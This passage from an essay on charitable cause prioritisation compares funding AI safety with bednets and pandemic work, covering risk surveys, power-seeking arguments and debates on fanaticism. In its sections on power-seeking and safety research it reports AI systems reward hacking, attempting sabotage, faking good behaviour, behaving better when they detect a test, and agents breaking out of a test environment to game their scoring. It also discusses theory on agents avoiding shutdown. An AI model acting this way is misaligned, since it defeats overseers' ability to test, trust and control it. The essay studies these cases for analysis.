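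Rethink Priorities thinks it reasonable to give the whole argument a low probability, perhaps below 1%. If all 18 premises are necessary and independent, the conclusion has a probability of 0.00038% if a donor gives each premise a 50% chance, 0.56% at 75% each, and 15% at 90% each. Bernard offers his figures only as an illustration, because some premises may not be necessary and the premises are correlated. For instance, an AI system able to control engineered viruses would probably also be better at stopping misaligned AI.

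The multiplication also understates the number of lives at stake. Several of the premises are about whether AI is dangerous now, which affects how much risk the programme can remove, and the billion-dollar example already accounts for that. If the donor gives each of the five premises about lowering the risk a 50% chance and takes the rest for granted, the chance of a safe future is about 3%. With 10¹⁴ lives in that future, the programme saves a life for about $32. Even with the 0.56% chance from all 18 premises, the cost is about $180 per life. If the chance is 0.00038%, the possibility of a safe future adds almost nothing to the 50 billion lives she would expect at a constant risk of 20%.

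### Changing the shape of the risk

Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, works in years where Thorstad works in centuries, which allows him to vary how long an intervention's effect lasts. The table shows some of his results for an action that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk for five years. The unit is one year of the world as it is now:

| Path of risk | Value stays constant | Value grows with the cube of time |
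|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.34 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.56 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 55,000 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.007 | 44,000 |

Assuming a time of perils instead of constant risk multiplies the value of the action by 18 if value stays constant. Cubic growth in value, which might describe a civilisation spreading through space, multiplies it by nearly 700 if risk stays constant. The two assumptions together multiply it by 110 million, because most of the growth comes long after a constant risk would probably have ended humanity. Adding a second dangerous period later lowers the result by only about a fifth.

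These results depend on the model's parameters. In *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a forum discussion of the model, its author agreed that the chosen parameters lacked enough data. He also discussed the objection that the default risk after the dangerous period is too high. In one of the report's worked examples, this later risk is still about 1% a century, a hundred times Ord's estimate for natural causes. If it were lower, the time of perils would raise the results by far more than a factor of 18.

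Muñoz Morán doubts that the effect of most interventions lasts more than 50 years. A new government may repeal a safety law after five years, or someone else might have passed the same law a few years later anyway. If the danger is spread evenly over the century, a programme that works for only five years does a twentieth as much good as one that works throughout, so a cost of $100 per life saved becomes $2,000. But if most of the danger from AI comes in those five years, the programme does most of the good that a century-long one would.

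The forum essay *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* goes further and expects the benefits of work on extinction to fade with time, since the measurable effects of health and development programmes fade over years or decades. It endorses the cut-off in Rethink Priorities' cost-effectiveness model, which counts no benefits from work on existential risk after the year 3023. In the billion-dollar example, assuming no other catastrophe, that cut-off leaves about 100 billion future lives at stake and a cost of $1,000 per expected life saved.

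The comparison with health programmes is weak because a country can catch up on lost income, but humanity can't recover from extinction. The benefit of preventing extinction fades only if something else would soon have killed everyone, and the models already include that possibility as background risk.

### What evidence could narrow the range

If the money works as well as the billion-dollar example assumes, the programme saves as many expected lives as nets when about 18 billion lives are at stake. Every estimate above exceeds that number, including the lowest population projections. If the money works a tenth as well, the threshold rises to 180 billion. The programme then saves fewer expected lives than nets on the 30 billion projection or with a constant risk of 20%, but still saves far more with a constant risk of 1%. Evidence about the future is therefore most useful to a donor who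 doubts that her money would achieve as much as the example assumes.

Some of that evidence will arrive within decades. Demographers can track whether any country with very low fertility returns to replacement level and stays there, and whether children from large families have large families themselves. A few lasting recoveries would undermine the projection of 30 billion births. Continued decline would support the projection but couldn't show what people will want in a thousand years.

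Evidence about later risk is harder to get. Humanity's survival so far limits how high the natural risk can be, but it is little evidence about the risk from technologies only decades old. Biologists can study whether detection and vaccines are improving faster than the ability to make new viruses. AI researchers can test whether a system keeps its goals when it helps to train its successor, at least over a few generations. Bernard also wants formal models to identify which of his premises the argument depends on, so that people can investigate those first.

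Such work could easily move a donor's estimate of a long, safe future from 10% to 1%, or back, but it is much less likely to make that future irrelevant to her average. If she otherwise expects a constant risk of 20%, a future of 10¹⁴ lives makes up most of her average unless she puts its probability below about one in 2,000. For a future of 10²⁴ lives, the threshold is one in 20 trillion, and no study of birth rates or AI systems could justify a probability that low.

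## How AI risk compares with pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids

A donor who wants to prevent human extinction still has to choose which risk to work on. The number of future lives at stake mostly cancels out of that comparison, so the choice depends on how likely each catastrophe is and how much her money would reduce that likelihood. Greaves and MacAskill's inputs imply that AI work saves about 5,500 times as many expected lives per dollar as pandemic work. Other estimates of the same risks imply a much smaller advantage for AI work.

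### Estimates for each risk

Ord gave his estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). They are his own judgements of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked a narrower question, about extinction by 2100. Its participants debated the risks for months in 2022 before giving final answers. They included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, as Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, recounts. The tournament columns show medians:

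| Risk | Ord | Tournament experts | Tournament superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | about 0.01% | 0.004% | 0.0043% |

AI is the largest risk in all three columns. If a billion dollars would remove the same share of any of these risks, spending it on AI risk would save 3 times as many expected lives as spending it on preventing engineered pandemics by Ord's and the experts' figures, and 38 times as many by the superforecasters'. Compared with preventing nuclear war, it would save 100 times as many by Ord's figures but about 5 times as many by those of both tournament groups. Only asteroids are far behind, since Ord puts their risk at one in a million.

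These estimates all predate ChatGPT, so the AI row is now mainly of historical interest. More recent surveys have asked only about AI.

### What the AI surveys asked

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reported the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. One question, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" without setting a date.

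AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after screening.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer, read each other's anonymous reasons and then answer again. Their 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports the results. The table also includes a survey of people prominent in work on existential risk:

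| Who answered, and when | Outcome | By when | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | Mean 21.5% for the most severe risk |
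| 59 people prominent in work on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| AI researchers, October 2026 | A catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | Over 40% gave at least 10% |

The median in the AI Impacts survey doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinion moved less than that suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few respondents change their minds. Grace and colleagues found that in 2023, 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In 2024 the figure was 51% across three versions of the question.

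### Why the answers differ so much

Much of the spread arises because people were asked about different outcomes. The Delphi figures are for a million deaths, or about one person in 8,000, so they can't be used in an extinction calculation. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Disempowerment is also broader than extinction. An AI takeover that left everyone alive would count under the AI researchers' question but not under the tournament's.

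Researchers' forecasts depend on how a question is worded, even when the outcome seems to be the same. In the 2024 round, they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't expect every occupation to be automated until 2098. Portfolio says AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of the extinction question. When a different study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, though a researcher can worry more about something else and still think extinction has a 10% chance.

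Surveys also reach different people. The audience at the Harvard event gave a median of about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure in 2023, probably because people who already worried about AI were more likely to come. Selection may affect the AI Impacts survey too, since nine in ten people invited didn't respond. It could also miss some of the best-informed people, because the leading AI companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts found its participants. Superforecasters earn their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and it is unclear how well their skill carries over to an event with no precedent.

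There is also real disagreement. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down guests' arguments on Lex Fridman's podcast and found that optimists and pessimists about extinction rarely differed over present facts. For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure, neither of which present-day data can settle.

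Estimates can vary more within a group than between groups. Among tournament participants whose estimates were above zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. A donor who doesn't know whom to trust should average the probabilities, and the high ones largely determine the result. If she gives equal weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI researchers' 10%, her estimate is about 5%.

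In the billion-dollar example, the cost of saving a life depends heavily on the risk estimate. If the programme removes a hundredth of the risk and only people alive today count, saving a life costs about $3,200 using the superforecasters' estimate and about $120 if the risk is 10%. Both costs are below the $5,500 per life for nets, provided that the catastrophe would kill everyone and the money works as well as the example assumes.

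### Frequencies and arguments

The evidence for asteroid risk is much better than for AI risk. Astronomers can count the large asteroids near Earth and calculate their orbits, and craters record past impacts. The main uncertainty is whether an impact would kill everyone.

Pandemics and wars have long records too, but those records include no engineered pandemic and no war between countries with large nuclear arsenals. One country has used nuclear weapons in one war. To estimate the chance that nuclear war would end humanity, forecasters need models of how smoke would cool the climate and how many people could still grow food.

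Humanity's long survival suggests that all natural risks together come to less than about 0.1% a century, according to a 2019 paper by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall that Hazem cites. Even the superforecasters' figure for AI is higher than that, so someone who trusts their figure can rank AI above all natural risks without knowing much about any particular one.

No such record exists for AI. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called a 10% chance "not an unreasonable estimate", but International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Estimates like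 these rest on arguments about how a very capable AI system would behave. If those arguments are bad, agreement among the people who accept them is weak evidence for the estimates.

### Would an AI system seek power?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a well-known version of the argument in 2021. He argued that by 2070, people could build AI systems that plan and act well enough to outcompete humans, and would have strong incentives to do so. Systems that share our goals would be much harder to build than systems that only look good enough to use. Some systems of the second kind would seek power over people and gain more of it until humanity lost control, which would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith estimated the probability that all of this would happen at about 5%, and later at more than 10%.

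Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the use of the instrumental convergence thesis to support two of these steps. The thesis holds that some things, such as power and resources, help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will pursue them. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but he argues that the case for these steps requires a much stronger claim, that many intelligent agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his own goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

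Researchers have tried to prove something close to this. In a 2021 paper, Alexander Turner and colleagues defined the power of a situation as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

power = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of (best total reward from this state − reward for being in it)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the agent cares more about later rewards. They proved that situations with more options give at least as much power under most goals, and that keeping options open tends to be the best choice.

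Suppose a far-sighted agent can either be switched off for good or enter a room where it can stay in any of three places. Each of these four final states has a different reward. If we shuffle the rewards at random, being switched off has the highest reward only a quarter of the time, so in this sense the agent does better by staying on under most goals.

Thorstad replies by adding Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states where the agent only counts sheep, the highest reward is there about 96% of the time. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep forever, and we could make AI safe by offering them the chance. If a clever agent would instead see that Dreamland is much like being switched off, we can learn little about what it will do by counting states.

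Thorstad also doubts that we can learn about real agents by shuffling rewards. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and that isn't a matter of luck, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. His upbringing shaped his values, and he expects training to shape an AI system's values.

### What defenders can answer

In a 2023 paper, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the theory to trained agents. They assume that an agent ends up with some goal consistent with its training rewards, and show that it is still likely to avoid being switched off in a new situation. This partly answers Thorstad's point about shuffling, because training has already ruled out many goals. But the result depends on simplifying assumptions and still relies on counting the goals that remain.

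Thorstad argues that the known cases of AI systems learning the wrong goal mostly involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. He says language models understand morality much better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it said no and gave good reasons.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research gave a language model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat, and also began to attempt sabotage and fake good behaviour. Safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. A good answer in a chat is therefore weak evidence about what a model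 will do. Thorstad himself notes that a system seeking power would have reason to hide it.

A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. An outside investigation, summarised in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, found that about 700 of 1,200 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and how to game it. In both cases, capable systems did things their developers plainly didn't want, but neither case shows a system trying to rule the world, so Thorstad's demand for a better argument on that point remains unmet.

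A donor whose estimate of AI risk depended on the argument should lower it, although a gap in the argument isn't evidence that AI is safe. If Thorstad persuades her to cut her estimate from 10% to 1%, it would match the tournament experts' figure for engineered pandemics. She would also have to consider dangers that don't require AI to seek power, such as a person using it to design a virus. That danger is both an AI risk and a pandemic risk, and better vaccines and early detection would reduce it however she classifies it.

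### How big do catastrophes get?

Another way to compare risks is to start from the sizes of past disasters. If deaths follow a power law with index α, the tail exponent used earlier for charities, the expected deaths from disasters of a given size change by a factor of 10^(1 − α) with each tenfold increase in size.

Some writers on catastrophic risk use an index of 1.6 for wars. With that index, expected deaths fall to about a quarter with each tenfold increase in a war's death toll. Wars that kill 100,000 to a million people would cause only 1/251 as many expected deaths as wars that kill 10 to 100, so a donor who wanted to save lives would focus on small wars. With an index of 0.6, expected deaths would grow by a factor of 2.5 with each tenfold increase, and the largest wars would account for most expected deaths.

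The historical record looks more like the second case. The two world wars killed more soldiers than all the other wars of the twentieth century combined. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset fitted a power law to 95 wars between states and reported an exponent of 1.53. That exponent describes the probability density and is always one higher than the index used here, so his index is 0.53, and expected deaths triple with each step. The convention is worth checking whenever a writer reports an exponent of about 1.5 or 1.6, because such a value means that large wars matter more under Clauset's convention and that small ones matter more under the one used here.

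Neither index measures the chance of extinction. The Second World War, the worst war on record, killed about 3% of humanity, so extinction would kill more than thirty times that share. Wars usually end when one side gives up, long before everyone is dead. The last survivors of any disaster may also be much harder to kill than the first victims, in which case the curve should fall faster as the death toll approaches 100%. An AI system trying to get rid of people would have no reason to stop after killing 10% of them, so the curve for AI might hardly fall at all.

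In the forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and their figures imply that about one such war in 54 would cause extinction. They gave AI a 2.1% chance of killing at least a tenth, with about one such catastrophe in six causing extinction. Between the deaths of a tenth of humanity and extinction, the implied index is 1.7 for nuclear war and 0.75 for AI. These are ratios of median guesses, but they suggest that forecasters don't expect one curve to fit both risks. Nuclear war and AI are therefore fairly close for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, though AI moves well ahead if extinction counts for much more than the deaths of those now living.

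### Safety spending since 2021

Coefficient Giving was spending under $30 million a year on AI safety when Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2021, and that should pass $1 billion this year. Thorstad also mentions that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, received more than $600 million. Hazem cites a September 2025 count of about 1,100 people working on AI safety at 113 organisations.

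If returns are logarithmic, a thirtyfold rise in spending makes the next dollar worth a thirtieth as much. That doesn't mean Greaves and MacAskill's figure is now thirty times too high, because they may have set it too low to begin with. Their assumption was that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk. Hazem uses a different one, taken from a suggestion in a forum comment, that each doubling of all the research done so far removes 5%. Applied to money, it gives these results:

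| Spent so far | Share of the risk that the next $1 billion removes |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 16% |
| $1 billion | 5% |
| $5 billion | 1.3% |
| $10 billion | 0.7% |

On this assumption, 1% is about right for a field that has already spent $7 billion. But Hazem says nobody has measured the 5%, and calls it the input he is least confident about.

### Does safety research work?

Researchers can test whether a technique makes today's models behave better. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert action before acting. Covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the model often detected it was being tested, and it behaved better when it did, so the true improvement may be smaller.

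The 2025 study of cheating on coding tasks also found a partial remedy. When researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated but no longer went on to commit sabotage. The fix takes little effort, and researchers found it only because they had studied the failure closely.

These results are good evidence that research can reduce particular failures in current models. They are weaker evidence that it can reduce the risk of extinction, which would probably involve more capable systems that could recognise a test and hide their aims. The attack on Hugging Face happened after both studies, so laboratory progress had not been enough to prevent a large failure in practice.

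The Delphi experts thought that "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts by companies and governments would cut the chance that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe by 2030 from about 17% to 9%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those efforts vague, so the experts may have imagined very different policies, and nobody estimated what they would cost. If halving the risk cost $50 billion and each billion reduced it by the same amount, $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the original risk, as the billion-dollar example assumes.

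### Could it make things worse?

Safety research can also raise the risk. In the comments on Hazem's post, Dickens argues that much past work did harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. He adds that research on current models may draw people away from harder problems that matter more for superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than twenty years, thinks it is hard to do any good on balance. He believes even useless work does harm, because it takes up attention and gives people false hope.

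Another commenter quotes the default settings for a small alignment project in Rethink Priorities' model. The project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and any effect it does have is 70% likely to be good. If a bad effect does as much harm as a good one does good, the expected benefit is 40% of what it would be if every effect were good. If a bad effect does twice as much harm, the figure drops to 10%, and the project would do harm on average if the chance of a good effect were below 67%.

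A donor can influence these odds by choosing which project to fund. According to Dickens, theoretical work with no commercial use is safer than work that makes products more reliable. The same concern applies to pandemics, since research on how viruses become more dangerous can help an attacker. Asteroid surveys carry much less of this risk.

### What one more researcher adds

Hazem, a first-year university student choosing a career, tried to work out how much good he would do in AI safety. He concluded that it would match giving about $5 million a year to GiveWell's charities. His main assumptions are:

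- The chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.75%, and each doubling of research effort removes 5% of it.
- He would have 3.6 working years before AI matched human abilities. Because junior researchers produce less, these count as 1.7 years, added to a total of about 15,000 for the whole field.
- Without him, 70% of his work would have happened anyway.
- About 90 billion lives are at stake, after allowing for other dangers and for the chance of recovery.

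Multiplying these gives about 1,650 expected lives over the career, worth about $9 million at his adjusted price of $5,400 per life. His own total is $13.6 million, so his spreadsheet must differ somewhat from the post.

The first input was wrong. Hazem had attributed the 0.75% to the forecasting group Samotsvety, until a member pointed out that the group's published figure was 25%. He couldn't say where his number came from, and he now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The researcher saves about 55,000 lives if the input is 25%, and about 840 if it is the superforecasters' 0.38%.

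If only people alive today count, Hazem's original inputs give about 150 lives saved. If the researcher costs $200,000 a year to employ, the same money over 3.6 years would buy enough nets to save about 130 people, which is roughly equal. The result also depends heavily on how replaceable he is. He notes that applications to a large training programme grow by 80% a year, while the number of working researchers grows by 25%. He thinks this suggests he would add something, but it could equally mean that plenty of others would take his place.

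### The next dollar for AI or pandemics

If returns are logarithmic and money works equally well against AI risk and engineered pandemics, the value of another dollar spent on either is proportional to the risk divided by current spending on it. Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitments to AI safety are roughly seven times those to biosecurity.

| Source of the risk estimates | AI risk against engineered pandemic risk | Better use of the next dollar |
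|---|---|---|
| Ord | 3 to 1 | Pandemics, by about 2 to 1 |
| Tournament experts | 3 to 1 | Pandemics, by about 2 to 1 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 38 to 1 | AI, by about 6 to 1 |

If the donor uses the AI researchers' 10% from December 2024 and the experts' 1% for pandemics, AI leads by about 1.5 to 1. Counting other funders could change the order again, because governments spend heavily on defence against disease and AI companies fund their own safety research. All of these ratios are far smaller than 5,500 to 1. A strong pandemic project could easily do more good than an average AI project, or the other way round, so the donor should look closely at the projects before choosing a cause.

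## Whether very small or uncertain probabilities should decide

A donor who gives $100 to the billion-dollar AI programme lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. If 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, she saves 100 lives on average, but she will almost certainly save nobody. The same $100 spent on bednets has about a one in 55 chance of saving a child. The AI donation therefore saves about 5,500 times as many lives on average, but many people don't believe this result even though they accept each step of the calculation.

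### The risk and the difference one donor makes

Few estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are as tiny as critics of longtermism sometimes suggest. AI researchers gave a median of 10% in the latest large survey, and even the superforecasters gave 0.38%. However, the chance that one donor's money decides whether the catastrophe happens is tiny.

Many ordinary choices involve a small chance of affecting something important. Greaves and MacAskill mention a citizen deciding whether to vote, and a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. Britain was in serious danger, and few people would call it irrational to enlist just because one more soldier was unlikely to change the outcome.

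Expected value depends only on the absolute fall in risk. Some other decision rules are based on how the whole world might turn out, so the 10% overall risk affects their results. Others are based only on what the donor herself achieves, so their results depend on the one-in-a-trillion chance that she makes the difference. Much of the disagreement about small probabilities is about whether to evaluate the whole outcome or only the donor's effect on it.

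Greaves and MacAskill argue that the probabilities aren't extreme when a society is making the decision. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. The billion-dollar programme changes the risk of extinction by ten times that much. A $10,000 gift changes it by only one in ten billion, and they admit that few everyday decisions depend on odds that small. They suspect that our intuitions about such small numbers are unreliable, but they regard the reliance on tiny probabilities as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

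### Fanaticism and the devil's deals

Fanaticism, in the version Wilkinson (2022) defends in *In defense of fanaticism*, is the view that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some finite payoff is so large that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the certain benefit. Expected value theory implies this if value has no upper limit. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more than 10¹⁵ people has a higher expected value than saving 1,000 people for certain.

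In Wilkinson's main example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the very distant future. The research has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives. Under expected value theory, she should fund it even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is wrong, but he thinks every way of avoiding that conclusion is worse.

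The best-known argument for his view is a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023). A dying woman has a ticket that guarantees her one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives her ten years with a probability of 99.9%. She accepts, and he then offers 100 years with a probability of 99.8%. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

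Each trade looks excellent, but after 693 of them she has less than a 50% chance of getting anything, and after about 27,600 her chance is one in a trillion. She makes 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working.

Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory for comparing gambles has to accept one of three unattractive conclusions:

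- It can be reckless, and approve of trading a certain good for an almost worthless ticket.
- It can be timid, and reject some trade in the series even though the prize is vastly larger and the probability only slightly lower.
- It can deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Timidity may seem the easiest to accept. Perhaps 10¹⁰⁰ happy years are hardly better than 10⁹⁹, so at some point the woman should stop. Beckstead and Thomas reply with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. Suppose we changed it so that a win usually saves 10,000 people, but one win in a hundred saves only 999. That seems a clear improvement. Raising the usual prize to 100,000 and lowering the unlucky one to 998 seems better again. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. If each change was an improvement,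 a large enough prize has made up for a slightly lower probability of saving anyone. A timid theory has to reject one of the changes, even though each saves at most one person fewer, and only in an unlikely case.

Timid theories also make our choices depend on events we can't affect. If value has an upper limit, how much good we can do depends on how close the universe already is to that limit. Ending extreme poverty on Earth might then be almost worthless because billions of happy beings once lived in another galaxy.

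### Wilkinson's further arguments

Suppose someone rejects fanaticism and says that no prize at odds of one in a trillion is better than saving 1,000 people for certain. Wilkinson asks how they would compare such a prize with saving one person for certain. If they think a large enough prize at those odds is better, their ranking changes when we multiply the stakes on both sides by 1,000, although the two choices have the same structure. If they think no prize at those odds is better than even the smallest certain benefit, then somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities such that, by their judgement, no prize at the lower one is better than a trivial prize at the higher one.

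Wilkinson's last argument concerns the Indus Valley civilisation, about which archaeologists know little. The total value of the world includes how well life went there, and nobody can change that now. Wilkinson proves that if a person's uncertainty about it has the right shape, adding it to both options makes the risky one at least as likely to reach every possible total, and more likely to reach some. Under almost any decision theory, she should then take the risk. But she already knows that if she spent years on research and learned exactly how well life went there, she would no longer think the risky option better, whatever she found.

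For Wilkinson's proof to show that a one-in-a-trillion gamble is better than one certain life, the uncertainty must have a spread of about a trillion lives, several times the number of people who have ever lived. Uncertainty about the Indus Valley is too small, though uncertainty about life on other planets might be large enough.

Russell (2021) objects in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* that the general principles behind the distant-galaxy and Indus Valley arguments are inconsistent with fanaticism, although narrower versions may still support it. Wilkinson defends the premises of a related argument against such objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that we can't fully satisfy our intuitions against fanaticism without giving up one of three very plausible principles. One of these principles is that any outcome can be made better or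 worse.

These arguments show that rejecting fanaticism has real drawbacks, but they don't show that a donor should fund AI safety. If she accepts fanaticism, she also has to consider positronium computers and every other project with some chance of an infinite payoff. AI work would be the best choice only if it gave her a better chance of such a payoff than the alternatives did, and she can't learn whether it does from any of the estimates of AI risk.

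### Ignoring small probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton proposed in 2019 that we treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. Part of his argument is that people live only once. Someone who takes the same gamble millions of times can expect their average result to be close to its expected value, but nobody lives long enough to average out a one-in-a-trillion chance. Wilkinson replies that this argument works better for decisions about one's own life than for moral decisions. So many people make moral decisions that if all of them maximise expected value, some of the long shots will succeed.

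Nothing in the proposal tells us where to put the threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000. In the billion-dollar example, the choice determines which gifts count at all:

| Threshold | Smallest contribution that counts |
|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | None, since even the full $1 billion falls short |
| One in a million | $100 million |
| One in a billion | $100,000 |
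| One in a trillion | $100 |

Small contributions also add up. Ten million people who each ignored the effect of their own $100 would together turn down the whole programme. The same problem arises when one person makes many decisions. An engineer who ignores any risk below one in a million could approve 10,000 shortcuts, each with a one in two million chance of causing a disaster, for a total risk of about 0.5%.

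The engineer can avoid this by judging all her shortcuts together. But a donor who does the same has to decide which gifts to group. Her own gifts this year have a negligible effect, but the combined effect of gifts from everyone who will ever fund AI safety may be well above any reasonable threshold.

Beckstead and Thomas point out another difficulty with ignoring tiny probabilities. Every outcome has a tiny probability if we describe it in enough detail. A 50% chance of ten happy years consists of countless slightly different ways of spending them, each very unlikely, so a person who ignored every unlikely outcome would ignore the whole offer. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better rule, which ignores the best and worst extremes of a gamble except to break ties. With a threshold of one in 10,000, a person sets aside the best and worst 0.01% of possible outcomes.

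If the donor applies this version to how the world turns out, it gives her little reason to withhold her $100 gift. An extinction risk of 5% is far too large to fall in the worst 0.01%, so even a change of one in a trillion counts. The rule would remove a one-in-a-million chance that humanity fills the galaxy, and with it most of the larger estimates of future lives. It would also remove the risk from asteroids, which Ord puts at one in a million. The rule excludes the gift only if she applies it to the difference she makes herself.

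### Three kinds of risk aversion

We can be cautious about long shots without ignoring them. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* begins with a choice between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The long shot saves more people on average (12 rather than 9.9), but many of us would choose the safer option.

Rethink Priorities distinguishes three attitudes to risk that people tend to confuse. A donor may care most about avoiding the worst states of the world, about not wasting her money or doing harm with it, or about not betting when the odds are unknown.

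The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known theory of the first attitude, risk-weighted expected utility. It starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by a weight:

weighted value = worst outcome + sum of (each improvement × r(chance of doing at least that well))

The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², a 10% chance of an improvement counts as only 1%, so good but unlikely outcomes lose most of their weight.

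In the billion-dollar example, the result depends on what the donor applies this function to. A donor who wants to avoid the worst applies it to the whole world. If the risk of extinction is 5%, the programme raises humanity's chance of survival from 95% to 95.001%, and near 95% the function gives a small change in probability 1.9 times its usual weight. A donor who wants to make a difference applies it to her own effect, a one-in-100,000 chance of saving everyone, which the function squares to one in ten billion.

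| Attitude | AI programme, people alive today | AI programme, 10¹⁴ future lives | Bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 82,000 | 1 billion | 180,000 |
| Avoiding the worst | 156,000 | 1.9 billion | 180,000 |
| Making a difference | 0.8 | 10,000 | 180,000 |

The figures are lives saved per $1 billion, after weighting. We can treat the nets as certain because a programme of that size will save close to the expected number. Avoiding the worst nearly doubles the value of the AI programme, while wanting to make a difference puts nets ahead even with 10¹⁴ future lives. But neither attitude prevents fanaticism. With 10²⁴ future lives, the AI programme scores 10¹⁴ in the last row, far more than nets. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point about Buchak's theory in general, since a large enough prize can overcome any fixed weight.

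Wanting to make a difference is natural, but it is odd for someone who cares only about how other people's lives go. The result also depends on whether we consider the difference made by one person or by a group. A person who gives $100 to nets has a one in 55 chance of saving a life, which counts as about one in 3,000 under this rule. If she thinks of herself as part of a group that gives $1 billion, the same gift helps to save 180,000 people almost for certain, although the children under the nets are equally safe either way.

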